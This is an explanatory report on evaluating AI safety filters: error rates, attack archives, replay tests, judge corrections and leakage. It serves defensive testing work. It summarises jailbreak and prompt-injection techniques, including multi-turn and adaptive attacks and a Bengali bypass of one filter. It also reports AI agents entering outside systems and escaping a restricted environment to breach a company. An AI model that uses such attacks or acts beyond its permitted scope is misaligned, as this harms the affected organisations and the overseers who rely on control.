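# Defense confidence in AI safety filters: replay tests, utility gates and promotion rules

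## What a safety filter does and what it means to trust one

A safety filter, also called a guardrail, is a classifier, rule set or model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and allows or blocks them. Most filters are used with a large language model, a program that generates text in response to a written prompt. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but some users get past the training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. A filter adds a check that does not depend on the model's refusal, but it also lets some attacks through and blocks some harmless requests. Before a developer relies on a filter or replaces it with a new one, someone has to measure how often it makes each mistake and decide how far to trust those measurements.

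### Where filters sit

An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak filters, that the same detection model adds more delay as an output filter because it has to wait for the answer, while an input filter can stop a bad request before the model writes anything. Output filters are still useful because a harmless-looking request can produce a plainly harmful answer. Other filters read the model's internal signals while it generates, which requires access that a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks.

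Agents, meaning models that call tools to send email or move money, also need a filter that examines each tool call before it runs. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, points out that an output filter cannot undo a tool action that has already happened. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) describes an action filter that refused high-risk actions unless the platform itself had recorded the user's confirmation. When an attacker rewrote the attacks after each refusal, the model proposed the forbidden action in 53.3% of cases, and the filter stopped every one. Production systems do not always have such a check. Uber's filter for its customer-facing agents, described in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), covers the user's request and the final response but not the agent's actions in between.

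### Rules, trained classifiers and models that read a policy

The simplest filters match words or patterns. They are fast, and anyone can see why they blocked something, but a reworded attack gets past them, and a broad word list blocks a lot of harmless text. Hong and colleagues tested an output filter that combined a check for refusals with a list of banned phrases. On six commercially hosted models, it cut the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer from 26.5% to 2.7%. It also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points.

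A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It has to infer the boundary from these examples because it never receives the written policy behind the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Such classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy and a piece of content together, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and return a conclusion. A developer can change the policy by editing text. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, in fields such as biology, OpenAI has a small classifier pick out everything that might be relevant and a slower reasoning model review it. A developer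 can also turn a general-purpose model into a filter with only a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each request, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does.

Uber's engineers compared several designs and chose a general language model that reads a policy listing each agent's permitted and forbidden purposes. A classifier trained on particular agents had done well on those agents but worse on new ones. Editing a policy may take minutes, but it changes what the filter blocks just as retraining does, so earlier test results no longer describe the filter in use.

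### Two errors, two rates

A filter's decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Filter allows it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Missed attack | Correct block |
| Legitimate request | Correct pass | False block |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks:

miss rate = missed attacks ÷ (missed attacks + correct blocks)

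false-block rate = false blocks ÷ (false blocks + correct passes)

Pal and colleagues call the first rate the "false-approved rate", and Wang and colleagues call it the "pass guardrail rate". The false-block rate is often called the false-positive rate.

Suppose a tester sends a filter 40 attacks and 500 legitimate requests, and the filter blocks 36 of the attacks and 5 of the legitimate requests. Its miss rate is 4 in 40, or 10%, and its false-block rate is 5 in 500, or 1%. It decided 531 of 540 cases correctly, so its accuracy is 98.3% even though it let through one attack in ten.

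Blocking everything brings a filter's miss rate to zero, and blocking nothing does the same for its false-block rate. Some published filters come close to blocking nothing. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts. The LlamaGuard models among them correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. So when *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a later filter in the same family, the number means little without a miss rate. One way to handle the trade-off is to cap one error rate and minimize the other. *Risk-certified prompt optimization* caps the miss rate and then looks for the system prompt that lets the most harmless traffic pass. An owner more worried about annoying customers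 might cap the false-block rate instead.

The model may still refuse an attack that passes the filter, which neither rate takes into account. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in a harmful output from the whole system, filter and model together. On the same attacks, it cannot be higher than the miss rate, because an attack must pass the filter before it can get a harmful answer. The rate also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides what counts as harmful. A strict judge yields a lower rate than a lenient one. Wang and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only the 5s as successes.

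All of these rates assume a particular attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and how many attempts they have. In Uber's threat model, for example, the attacker is an outside user who can query the agent without limit and read every reply, but cannot see its hidden instructions or tamper with its tools, memory or documents. Security researchers call this black-box access. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's parameters. Gray-box access is in between and provides some extra information, such as the probabilities of the words the model chose. Uber's threat model leaves out malicious instructions hidden in documents that the agent retrieves, so Uber's published error rates are no reason to trust the filter against them.

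### Why "blocks 95% of attacks" is incomplete

A buyer can't tell how well a filter will perform for them from a vendor's claim that it blocks 95% of attacks, even if the claim is true.

A filter's test score depends heavily on which attacks the vendor used. Young scored ten filters separately on prompts from published collections and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the filters' training data included public test prompts. The new prompts also relied heavily on business and research pretexts, so they may have been harder, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap for Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta. It blocked all of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet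 and none of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Pooling the two sets gives a block rate of 76%, which mostly reflects how many prompts of each kind the tester included.

The risk of a successful attack also depends on the number of attempts. If an attack has a 5% chance of passing and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Repeats of a failed technique tend to fail again, which helps the defender, but attackers also learn from each refusal. In Yin's experiment, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against a keyword filter 20% of the time. When the attacker could rewrite each attack after seeing it blocked (an adaptive attack), the cumulative success rate reached 83.3% by the seventh round. The sample was small, with 30 scenarios on a purpose-built test system, but keyword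 filters are obviously weak against attackers who can keep changing their wording.

The 95% figure also doesn't measure how much the filter hinders harmless use, which varies with the traffic. Wang and colleagues measured false blocks on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The highest rate for any filter was 8.3% on the ordinary instructions and 22.1% on the harmful-looking requests. A service for novelists or nurses will probably receive more of these harmful-looking requests than a taxi-booking service will. In an extreme case from Yin, two pairs of defenses each held attack success to zero, but one pair completed all 20 of the harmless tasks in the test and the other completed none.

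Finally, a block rate does not measure how the model behind the filter responds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that a prompt which passes a filter "still has to elicit something harmful". All of the Bengali prompts passed Prompt Guard, but only 4.4% drew a harmful answer from the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figure was also 4.4% with no filter, so all of the protection came from the model. A low attack success rate does not always mean that the model is safe, however. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plainly worded harmful requests but to only 24.8%, on average, once attack methods had disguised them. In some cases the model could not understand the disguised request. A more capable replacement might understand it, and the attack success rate could then rise with no change to the filter.

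For these reasons, Hong and colleagues treat an attack success rate as a property of the whole configuration (model, attack, defense, sample of prompts and judge) and compare two rates directly only when all five match. No standard formula converts such results into a measure of trust. Yin complains that buyers have no framework for determining what a defense guarantees, and proposes classifying defenses by the source of their guarantee, but this classification is not an accepted standard.

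In this report, "defense confidence" means how strongly the evidence supports a stated claim about a filter's error rates under a stated threat model. The same filter can merit a lot of confidence for one claim and almost none for another. A developer can test a claim such as "Against outside users with ten attempts each, this filter misses at most 5% of attacks of the kinds seen last quarter, and blocks at most 1% of our customers' requests." The claim "This filter is 95% effective" is too vague to support or refute.

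### From a recorded attack to an enforced filter

The tests come in a rough order. The developer stores each known attack in an attack archive. When someone proposes a new filter (the candidate) to replace the one in production (the incumbent), the developer runs the archived attacks against the candidate and scores the results. This is a replay test. The candidate must also pass a utility gate, which limits how much usefulness can be lost, no matter how many attacks the candidate blocks. A promotion rule, written in advance, sets out which results allow the candidate to move on. The candidate then runs in shadow mode, where the developer logs its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. Next, the developer enforces those decisions on a small part of the traffic, then on the rest. If something goes wrong, the developer keeps or restores the incumbent. Pal and colleagues describe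 much the same sequence at Uber, where a human reviewer must approve every activation.

Most of these methods began in ordinary software development. Programmers have long rerun old tests after each change to a program to catch regressions, which are losses of something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies this practice to attacks. Testers search for prompts that break the system, sort the successful ones, and turn some of them into repeatable tests. *Chronicle* (2026) does something similar for agents, making a regression test from a recorded incident and one assertion about what the agent should have done. Shadow mode and limited enforcement come from staged releases, in which a company gives new software to a few users before it gives it to everyone. The gates between stages need testing too. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026)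 tested its automated release checks by deliberately removing key safety constraints from an application, and the checks rejected the damaged version. These methods are weaker against attacks than against ordinary bugs, because an attacker looks for another way in after a programmer fixes the first.

### A worked example

The later calculations use an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day. One in 10,000 is an attack, so the service receives 100 attacks a day. Its archive holds 1,000 recorded attacks, divided into 50 attack families of 20. An attack family is a group of attacks that share one technique, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. The service also keeps 20,000 benign requests for testing.

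Filter A, the incumbent, misses 60 of the 1,000 recorded attacks and wrongly blocks 60 of the 20,000 benign requests. On these two test sets its miss rate is 6% and its false-block rate is 0.3%. The owner of the service will accept a false-block rate of at most 0.4%.

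## Recording attacks, replaying them and scoring the result

The hypothetical service can run its 1,000 recorded attacks against any filter its engineers propose. Without recordings, a tester would have to attack filter A one week and its proposed replacement the next. If the replacement did better, nobody could tell whether it was stronger or had faced weaker attacks.

Dreadnode, a security company, had this problem with an automated defender and described its solution at the 2026 Black Hat conference. One team of AI agents attacked a test network while another read the network's logs and tried to work out what the attackers had done. The attackers took a different route each time, so if the defenders scored higher after a change to the defense, the attack might just have been easier to follow. Dreadnode built a replay engine that saves the state of the attack and of the network, then streams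 the recorded logs to the defenders at their original speed. The attack is now the same every time, so any difference in score comes from the change to the defense or from randomness in the defender itself.

Dreadnode's defenders rewrote their own instructions and tools after each round of tests. Over six rounds, their overall score rose from 55% to 75% on the attacks they learned from, and from 54% to 72% on attacks that Dreadnode had held back. The gain on held-back attacks matters more, because a defender tuned on a fixed set of recordings can get better at those recordings without getting better at stopping other attacks.

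### What a record has to hold

A tester who wants to repeat an attack needs more than the prompt that worked.

| Part of the record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, in order | The last message may look harmless without the build-up |
| System prompt and the policy in force | Nobody can tell whether the request broke a rule |
| Versions and settings of the model and the filter | Nobody can tell which change moved the score |
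| Retrieved text and tool results | The replay fetches today's version of a document, which may no longer contain the malicious text |
| Starting state and time, for agents | The same action may be legitimate in the replay |
| Outcome, and who or what judged it | There is no earlier result to compare with |
| Attack family | Twenty variants of one trick look like twenty discoveries |
| Source and date | The tester may use attacks that the candidate saw in training |

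The full conversation matters because an attacker can spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six openly available models, four of which refused all 100 single-message attacks. When the attacks ran over four turns, with a monitor watching the conversation, they succeeded against those four models between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time. If an archive kept only the last message of such a conversation, a tester might mark a filter down for allowing an innocent question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

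The model's version matters just as much. The 100 single-message attacks that failed completely on four models succeeded 56% of the time on IBM's Granite 4.1 and 24% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4. A record that an attack "worked" therefore means little unless it also names the model.

Whether an agent's tool call is allowed can depend on the policy and the time. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that check tool calls against a written policy, such as a cap on the size of a transfer. Every violating call in the tests used a tool that the policy allowed. The call broke the policy because of the amount, the record or the time, so the same call could be legitimate under another policy. Some of the policies ban an operation during certain hours or limit how far back someone may date an entry. Replaying a call using the current time could therefore change the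 correct decision, so the researchers fixed the reference time and the starting state of the database.

They also gave the filter only the information available before the call ran: the request, the proposed call, the policy and the visible state. They used the result of the call only for labelling. A candidate filter tested on the whole record, including the result, would have information that it will never have in production.

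Storing the filter's score or grade as well as its final decision also helps. The filter that Shang and colleagues trained grades each call and blocks only those with the top grade. The saved grades let them work out the effect of a stricter rule without rerunning any model. On their main test set, attack success would have fallen from 8.22% to 2.99%, and the share of legitimate episodes with a blocked call would have risen from 7.48% to 12.52%.

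### Where the records come from

Red teams, which attack a system at its developer's request, usually supply the most complete records because they can log everything. Many now use models to write attacks. Shang and colleagues had a model write four versions of each violating request, ranging from a direct one to one phrased like routine work. This fills an archive quickly, but analysts later need family labels that link the four versions so they don't treat them as independent.

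A bug bounty pays outsiders for attacks that work. It reaches people whose habits and ideas differ from those of the developer's own team. Since payment usually depends on showing a result, the reports lean towards successful attacks. If a report is only a pasted prompt or a screenshot, the developer has to reproduce the attack to complete the record.

Production incidents are the best evidence of what goes wrong in practice, but only if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review,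 and Claude found no other case as severe. In these incidents the model itself acted outside its permitted scope, and no user was attacking a filter. But a developer who collects attacks from production logs has the same problem, because the archive omits attacks that nobody detected, and those may be the most important ones for a new filter to stop.

Published attacks are easy to collect. Pratap and colleagues took most of their 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and research datasets. Published attacks let different groups compare results, but a filter's makers are also most likely to have trained on them, as Young suspected had happened with Qwen3Guard. Model developers can read them too, which may be why four of the six models refused every one.

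The developer's choice of which attacks to keep also affects the comparison. If the archive contains only attacks that got past the incumbent, the incumbent misses all of them, and almost any other filter will look better. Keeping the attacks that the incumbent blocked fixes this, and is the only way to notice that a candidate lets through something the incumbent stopped.

### Replaying the filter alone

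In the simplest replay, the tester sends stored text to the candidate filter and notes whether the filter allows or blocks it. An input filter needs only the recorded request, while an output filter needs the recorded answer. The model behind the filter does not run, so the test takes little enough time and compute to repeat after every change. It gives a miss rate directly, and nobody has to judge new answers.

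Shang and colleagues tested their filters this way on stored tool calls, 3,521 of them in the main test set. Their scoring program went through each episode's calls in order and stopped at the first one the filter blocked. If a violating call had already gone through, the attack counted as a success, because a later block can't undo a transfer. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero, but they warn that separate runs could still produce different outputs.

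A replay of the filter alone can't show whether the model would have refused the attacks that got through. It can also go out of date, because the recorded answers came from whichever model the service was using at the time, and after an upgrade an output filter will have to catch answers that read differently. A replayed agent episode ends when the filter blocks a call, whereas a live agent might then propose a slightly different one. That makes it hard to compare a filter tested on stored calls with an agent that has the policy in its own instructions and can revise its plan. Shang and colleagues measure both and acknowledge this difference.

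### Does it help to keep adding attacks?

Shang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison to see whether collecting attacks leads to a better filter. Their archive holds short descriptions of attack strategies, which a model uses to write new attacks for training the filter rather than testing it. They used the same test attacks throughout.

The researchers trained two copies of the same filter for ten rounds. One copy trained against a fixed archive of 18 strategies, and the other against an archive that grew to 25 as they added strategies that had passed a trial against the filter. They then tested both copies on scenarios from the same groups as the training scenarios ("in domain") and from other groups ("out of domain"). The table also gives the in-domain results under the stricter rule, which blocks every call the filter flags for checking or anything more serious.

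| | Fixed archive | Growing archive |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, in domain | 10.84% | 8.22% |
| Legitimate episodes with a block, in domain | 6.73% | 7.48% |
| Attack success, out of domain | 9.21% | 7.89% |
| Legitimate episodes with a block, out of domain | 5.92% | 5.92% |
| Attack success, in domain, stricter rule | 2.80% | 2.99% |
| Legitimate episodes with a block, in domain, stricter rule | 12.52% | 12.52% |

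In domain, the filter with the growing archive missed 44 of 535 attacks, and the other filter missed 58. The 95% interval for the difference in miss rates, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, is 1.31 to 4.11 percentage points. The filter with the growing archive also had an over-blocking rate 0.75 points higher. Out of domain, the two filters missed 12 and 14 of 152 attacks, and the interval includes zero, so the growing archive may have made no difference there.

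Of the 15 in-domain attacks that only the growing-archive filter stopped, the fixed-archive filter had flagged 13 for verification, which didn't stop the call. Under the stricter rule, which also stops flagged calls, the fixed-archive filter misses one fewer attack than the growing-archive filter on each test set. The added strategies seem mainly to have made the filter block calls it would otherwise have flagged. Each version had only one training run, so another pair of runs might come out differently.

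This experiment modestly supports the idea that a growing archive produces a better filter. The reason for adding attacks to a test archive doesn't depend on that result. The developer wants to know that the next filter still stops the attacks that earlier ones learned to stop. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly separates fixed tests for known risks from adversarial auditing for stress-testing. An archive can't contain attacks that nobody has tried yet, so those need other tests.

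### Letting the model answer again

The tester measures an attack success rate by sending each recorded attack through the filter and the model together and judging the new answer. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

A result from Pratap and colleagues shows how much a single run can mislead. One defense they tested, which flags text with unusual word sequences, flagged nothing in 3,000 records because the attacks read like ordinary English. Yet attack success on Phi-4 was 24% without the defense and 11% with it, while on Google's Gemma 4 it rose from 0% to 5%. The filter can't have caused either change. The most likely causes are chance variation between runs or some other difference in the set-up, but a developer who saw only the Phi-4 numbers could easily have concluded that the filter halved the risk.

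Chance can also make a candidate look better than it is when the archive stores only attacks that have succeeded. Suppose each attack works 30% of the time, and the developer stores it after seeing it work once. If the developer replays these attacks against an unchanged system, only about 30% will succeed. Compared with the recorded outcomes, which are all successes, this will look like a large improvement. The developer should therefore replay the attacks against the incumbent as well, with the same model and the same number of runs, instead of relying on the recorded outcomes.

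When an attack is run several times, the developer can report its success rate per attempt or per attacker. If an attack works 30% of the time and the runs are independent, an attacker with five attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should choose the measure that fits the threat model and must use the same number of runs for both filters. Running one attack fifty times gives a better estimate of that attack's success rate, but it doesn't show how the filter handles other attacks.

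### When a block changes the conversation

A recorded conversation shows only one way an attack could have gone. Suppose an attacker's first message sets up a story, the second asks for the next chapter, and the third slips in a harmful request. The incumbent filter allowed all three. If the candidate filter blocks the first message, the recorded second message makes no sense because there is no story to continue. The real attacker might have reworded the opening, tried something else or given up.

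When the candidate filter blocks a message partway through a replayed attack, the tester could stop and count the attack as defeated. This is simple, but it favors the candidate because it assumes that the attacker never tries again. The tester could send the remaining messages anyway, but this tests the filter on a conversation that would probably never take place. A person or another model could write new messages in response to the block, which is more realistic, but then the two filters no longer face the same attack and the test becomes adaptive.

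A replayed attack can fail even if the filter blocks nothing. The model may answer the first message differently this time, so that the second recorded message refers to something missing from the conversation. The test then counts the failure as a success for the filter, even though the filter didn't cause it.

One partial solution is to replay the conversation with its recorded answers. The tester gives the candidate filter the first message, then the first message with its recorded answer and the second message, and so on, and notes where the filter first blocks. If it blocks before the harmful answer, it would have interrupted this conversation in time. The tester can compare how early two filters block without running the model, but can't tell what the attacker would have done next.

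A defense that only watches is easier to replay faithfully. Dreadnode's defending agents read logs and recommend repairs but take no action, so they could not have changed the recorded attack. A monitor also can't change an attack until someone acts on its first alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers tests on recorded incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI re-ran that incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

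### People, programs and models as judges

When the model generates new answers, developers need a way to decide which are harmful. Ordinary software can sometimes do this. Dreadnode used it to extract what the attacking agents had achieved from the raw output of their tools, and did not count an agent's claim to control the network unless the output confirmed it. Shang and colleagues wrote checks that compare, for example, the amount of a proposed transfer with the limit in the policy. Writing a program that decides whether a long answer would give a criminal real help is much harder, so developers usually rely on people, models or both.

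A model can judge every answer in a large replay, while people can usually check only a sample. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, itself a safety filter, as their judge, and had three people check a subset of its labels and settle disagreements by majority vote. Young found low catch rates for LlamaGuard filters, which is a reason for caution. Those rates do not carry over to judging an answer against written criteria, which is a different task, but a developer should measure a judge's errors before trusting its labels. Developers should also avoid judging a filter with a closely related model, because both may overlook the same harmful answers and the score would not show those misses.

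Shang and colleagues compared a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, with their programmed checks on the records they released for training and development. The model's labels matched the checks on 915 of the 1,095 calls that the checks classed as violations (83.6%) and on 1,930 of the 1,941 that they classed as compliant (99.4%). The checks were inconclusive on another 275 calls, and the model labelled 129 of those as violations. Some disagreements remain unresolved, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the checks.

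A human reviewer labeled 100 test episodes without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 98 of those labels. The other two labels were "violating", but the reviewer considered the episodes compliant.

These numbers do not show that people judge better than models. The 100 episodes came from a test set in which every case had passed a programmed check and a human review. The researchers discarded cases that failed instead of relabelling them, so many doubtful cases were probably gone before the reviewer started. The model's figures come from different records that had not gone through the same human review. A fair comparison would give both judges the same unfiltered answers, hide which filter produced each one, and have several people settle the correct label.

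The developer also needs a rule for runs that produce no usable result, and should set it before anyone sees the results. In one condition that Pratap and colleagues tested, 43 of 600 runs ended in errors. Attack success on the completed runs was 10.66%, compared with 13.33% without a defense. If all 43 lost runs had been successful attacks, the rate would have been higher than with no defense. Shang and colleagues took a cautious approach to a related problem by scoring a filter's unreadable responses as allowing the call.

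### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the developer knows how often a judge errs, a formula can correct the observed attack success rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless. The judge's count of harmful outputs includes some real ones and some false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

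Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels 7% of outputs harmful, the true rate is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.85, or about 2.4%.

The correction is large because harmful outputs are rare. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 24 are harmful, and the judge flags about 22 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 976, or about 49. So more than two-thirds of the "successful attacks" in the judge's count are harmless outputs. People rereading the flagged outputs would remove most of these false alarms, but they would not find the harmful outputs that the judge missed.

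A judge can also understate the danger, so a developer cannot assume which way its errors go. If the programmed checks in *AgentPolicyForge* were always right, the model judge's sensitivity would be 83.6% and its specificity 99.4%. With those error rates, an observed 7% would correspond to a true rate of about 7.8%.

The formula has several weaknesses:

- **It can give impossible answers.** With the first judge, an observed rate of 4% gives a true rate of −1.2%. The judge should raise false alarms on about 5% of harmless outputs, so a total of 4% means that chance played a part or that the 95% figure is wrong for these outputs.
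- **It breaks down when the judge is poor.** If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the judge labels harmful and harmless outputs alike at the same rate. The formula then divides by zero, and close to that point a small error in any input produces a huge error in the answer.
- **It is very sensitive to specificity when attacks rarely succeed.** With an observed rate of 7%, a specificity of 94% gives a true rate of 1.2%, and a specificity of 96% gives 3.5%. A developer who estimated specificity from a few hundred answers would have trouble telling those two values apart.
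- **It assumes that the judge errs equally often everywhere.** A judge might do well on plain answers and badly on role-play or in another language. If the test outputs differ from those used to measure the judge, the correction can make the estimate worse.

The last problem can distort a comparison between two filters even when the tester uses one judge for both. Suppose the judge labels 7% of outputs harmful with each filter, and its sensitivity is 90% in both cases. The candidate filter changes what reaches the model, though, and the judge's specificity is 97% on the resulting answers, compared with 95% on the incumbent's. The true rate of harmful outputs is then about 2.4% for the incumbent and 4.6% for the candidate. The developer needs human-checked answers from both systems to notice this difference.

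If the error rates really are the same for both, the false alarms cancel, and the true difference equals the observed difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the first judge, an observed difference of 2 percentage points means a true difference of about 2.4 points.

### Candidate B on the archive

The engineers at the invented service propose a new filter, candidate B. They start by replaying the 1,000 recorded attacks against filter A and candidate B, with no model behind either filter. Filter A misses 60 attacks (6%) and candidate B misses 40 (4%), so candidate B lets through a third fewer attacks on this archive.

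The totals don't show which attacks B misses. At one extreme, all 40 are among the 60 that A misses, so B catches 20 more attacks and loses none. At the other, B catches all 60 of A's misses but lets through 40 attacks that A blocks today. The net gain is 20 in both cases, so the engineers should list and read every attack that A blocks and B misses before going further.

They should also check how the gain of 20 is spread across families, because it is exactly the size of one family. B may have learned to stop a single technique that A misses completely, while performing the same as A on everything else. That would still be useful, but much narrower than catching one more attack in each of 20 families. Whether the gain could be luck also depends on this spread.

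Wrong labels could also explain a gap of this size. If 2% of the archive's records (20 records) were really legitimate requests, a filter that correctly allowed them would be scored with 20 misses, and one that wrongly blocked them would get credit. The records on which A and B disagree are worth checking first, because only those affect the comparison.

No judge has looked at any answers yet, so the judge correction does not apply to these miss rates. The engineers have to run the model to find attack success rates. If A and B are input filters with stable decisions, the engineers can skip the attacks each filter blocks. Running each missed attack five times would take 300 answers for A and 200 for B, instead of 10,000 to run the whole archive five times with each filter.

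If the service's 100 daily attacks resembled the archive, A would let through about six a day and B about four. But real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the kinds of attacks in the archive, and B might be catching more attacks only because it blocks more requests of every kind. The engineers have not yet run B on the 20,000 benign requests.

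## Testing beyond the recorded attacks

The engineers could raise candidate B's replay score to 100% by training it on all 1,000 recorded attacks, but the resulting filter might still miss a lightly edited copy of any of them. Even if a filter never trained on the archive, the replay test covers only attacks written before the filter existed, and real attackers change their methods once a filter blocks them.

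In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked AI agents by planting instructions in the documents and messages the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. Against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, a standard recorded attack failed every time. An automated attacker that could revise its text after each attempt succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. Adding Prompt Guard, Meta's filter, changed neither number. A developer who replayed only the recorded attack would have seen a perfect score with the filter in place, but the model already resisted that attack without the filter.

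### Four tests of increasing difficulty

A developer can move away from the recorded attacks in stages.

| Test | What is new to the filter | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | The text of each attack, but not its family | The filter learned more than the exact text of its training examples |
| Reworded versions | The wording, while the technique and the goal stay the same | The filter does not depend on particular words |
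| Withheld families or dates | A whole technique, or everything recorded after a certain day | The filter can catch some attacks that its makers did not have |
| Adaptive attack | An attack developed against this filter | An attacker with a stated amount of effort and access did not get through |

The invented service's archive has 50 families of 20 attacks. The engineers can train on 800 attacks and test on the other 200 in two ways. They can hold back four attacks from every family, or they can hold back ten whole families so that the training data contains none of the techniques in the test. Suppose a filter misses 3% of the test attacks with the first split and 30% with the second. It is much worse at catching techniques that were missing from its training data.

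Withholding attack families requires control over the filter's training. A company that buys a finished filter can instead test it on attacks first recorded after the vendor stopped collecting data. Neither method guarantees that the test attacks are new, because a withheld family may resemble one in the training data and a recent attack may use an old technique.

*LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes how Meta's developers tried to test Prompt Guard on unfamiliar material. They built a jailbreak test set from sources unlike the training data, then machine-translated it into eight more languages. This is better evidence than a held-out test, but the jailbreaks weren't written to beat Prompt Guard in particular. When Nasr and colleagues targeted the filter, their automated attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it.

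### How test attacks leak into the training data

A held-out test should present techniques from the filter's training data in new text. Near-duplicates break this condition. If a model writes four versions of one attack and a random split puts three in training and one in the test, the filter may catch the fourth only because it resembles the other three. Developers can prevent this by grouping near-duplicates before splitting the data and keeping each group entirely on one side.

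*Chasing Shadows* (2025) measures how much leakage inflates a score. The researchers trained models to find security flaws in code, then trained them again with part of the test set added to the training data. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws found with the share of alerts that were correct. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Safety filters can memorize test items in the same way, though the size of the effect may differ.

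*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme result. A widely used detector from the company Protect AI scored a perfect 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. Memorization probably explains part of the drop. However, those 200 prompts come from JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are plain requests without tricks, and a detector built to spot planted instructions could let them through because they are a different kind of input.

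Differences between the test sets also make it harder to interpret the fall that Young measured for Qwen3Guard-8B, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Those figures are accuracies over attacks and harmless prompts together. Harmless prompts made up more than a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts, and that difference alone could raise the public score. Yet even if the filter classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught more than 80% of the public attacks, and it cannot have caught more than 36% of the new ones. It therefore did catch a smaller share of the new attacks, though these figures don't show why. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. A small gap is reassuring only if the public score is high, because a filter that does equally badly on both sets has no gap.

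Developers can search for near-duplicates by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finding the closest training example for each test example. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a filter that checks an agent's individual steps, applied this method to the task instructions in its tests. At least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest neighbor in the training data, where identical texts score 1, so near-copied instructions are unlikely to explain the filter's results. Similarity scores could not show whether overlapping tool descriptions had helped, so the researchers also checked a model trained on filtered data and found no systematic loss. An archive still needs family labels after such a check, because two attacks can use the same trick but otherwise differ.

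Some leakage is beyond the developer's control. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's account of its own benchmark, points out that public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of the general models that modern detectors are built on. It suggests testing on attack patterns created after the general model's training ended. Engineers can also cause leakage themselves by reading the missed attacks, adjusting the filter and rerunning the same test, which fits the filter to the test by hand. A second test set that they rarely open protects against this.

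### Rewording the attacks

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how rewording attacks affected a filter made of eight text patterns. The attacks covered five categories from the security organization OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks for language-model applications. The targets were small test programs, not real applications. One had no protection, one had only the filter, one had only usage limits, and one had both along with further controls.

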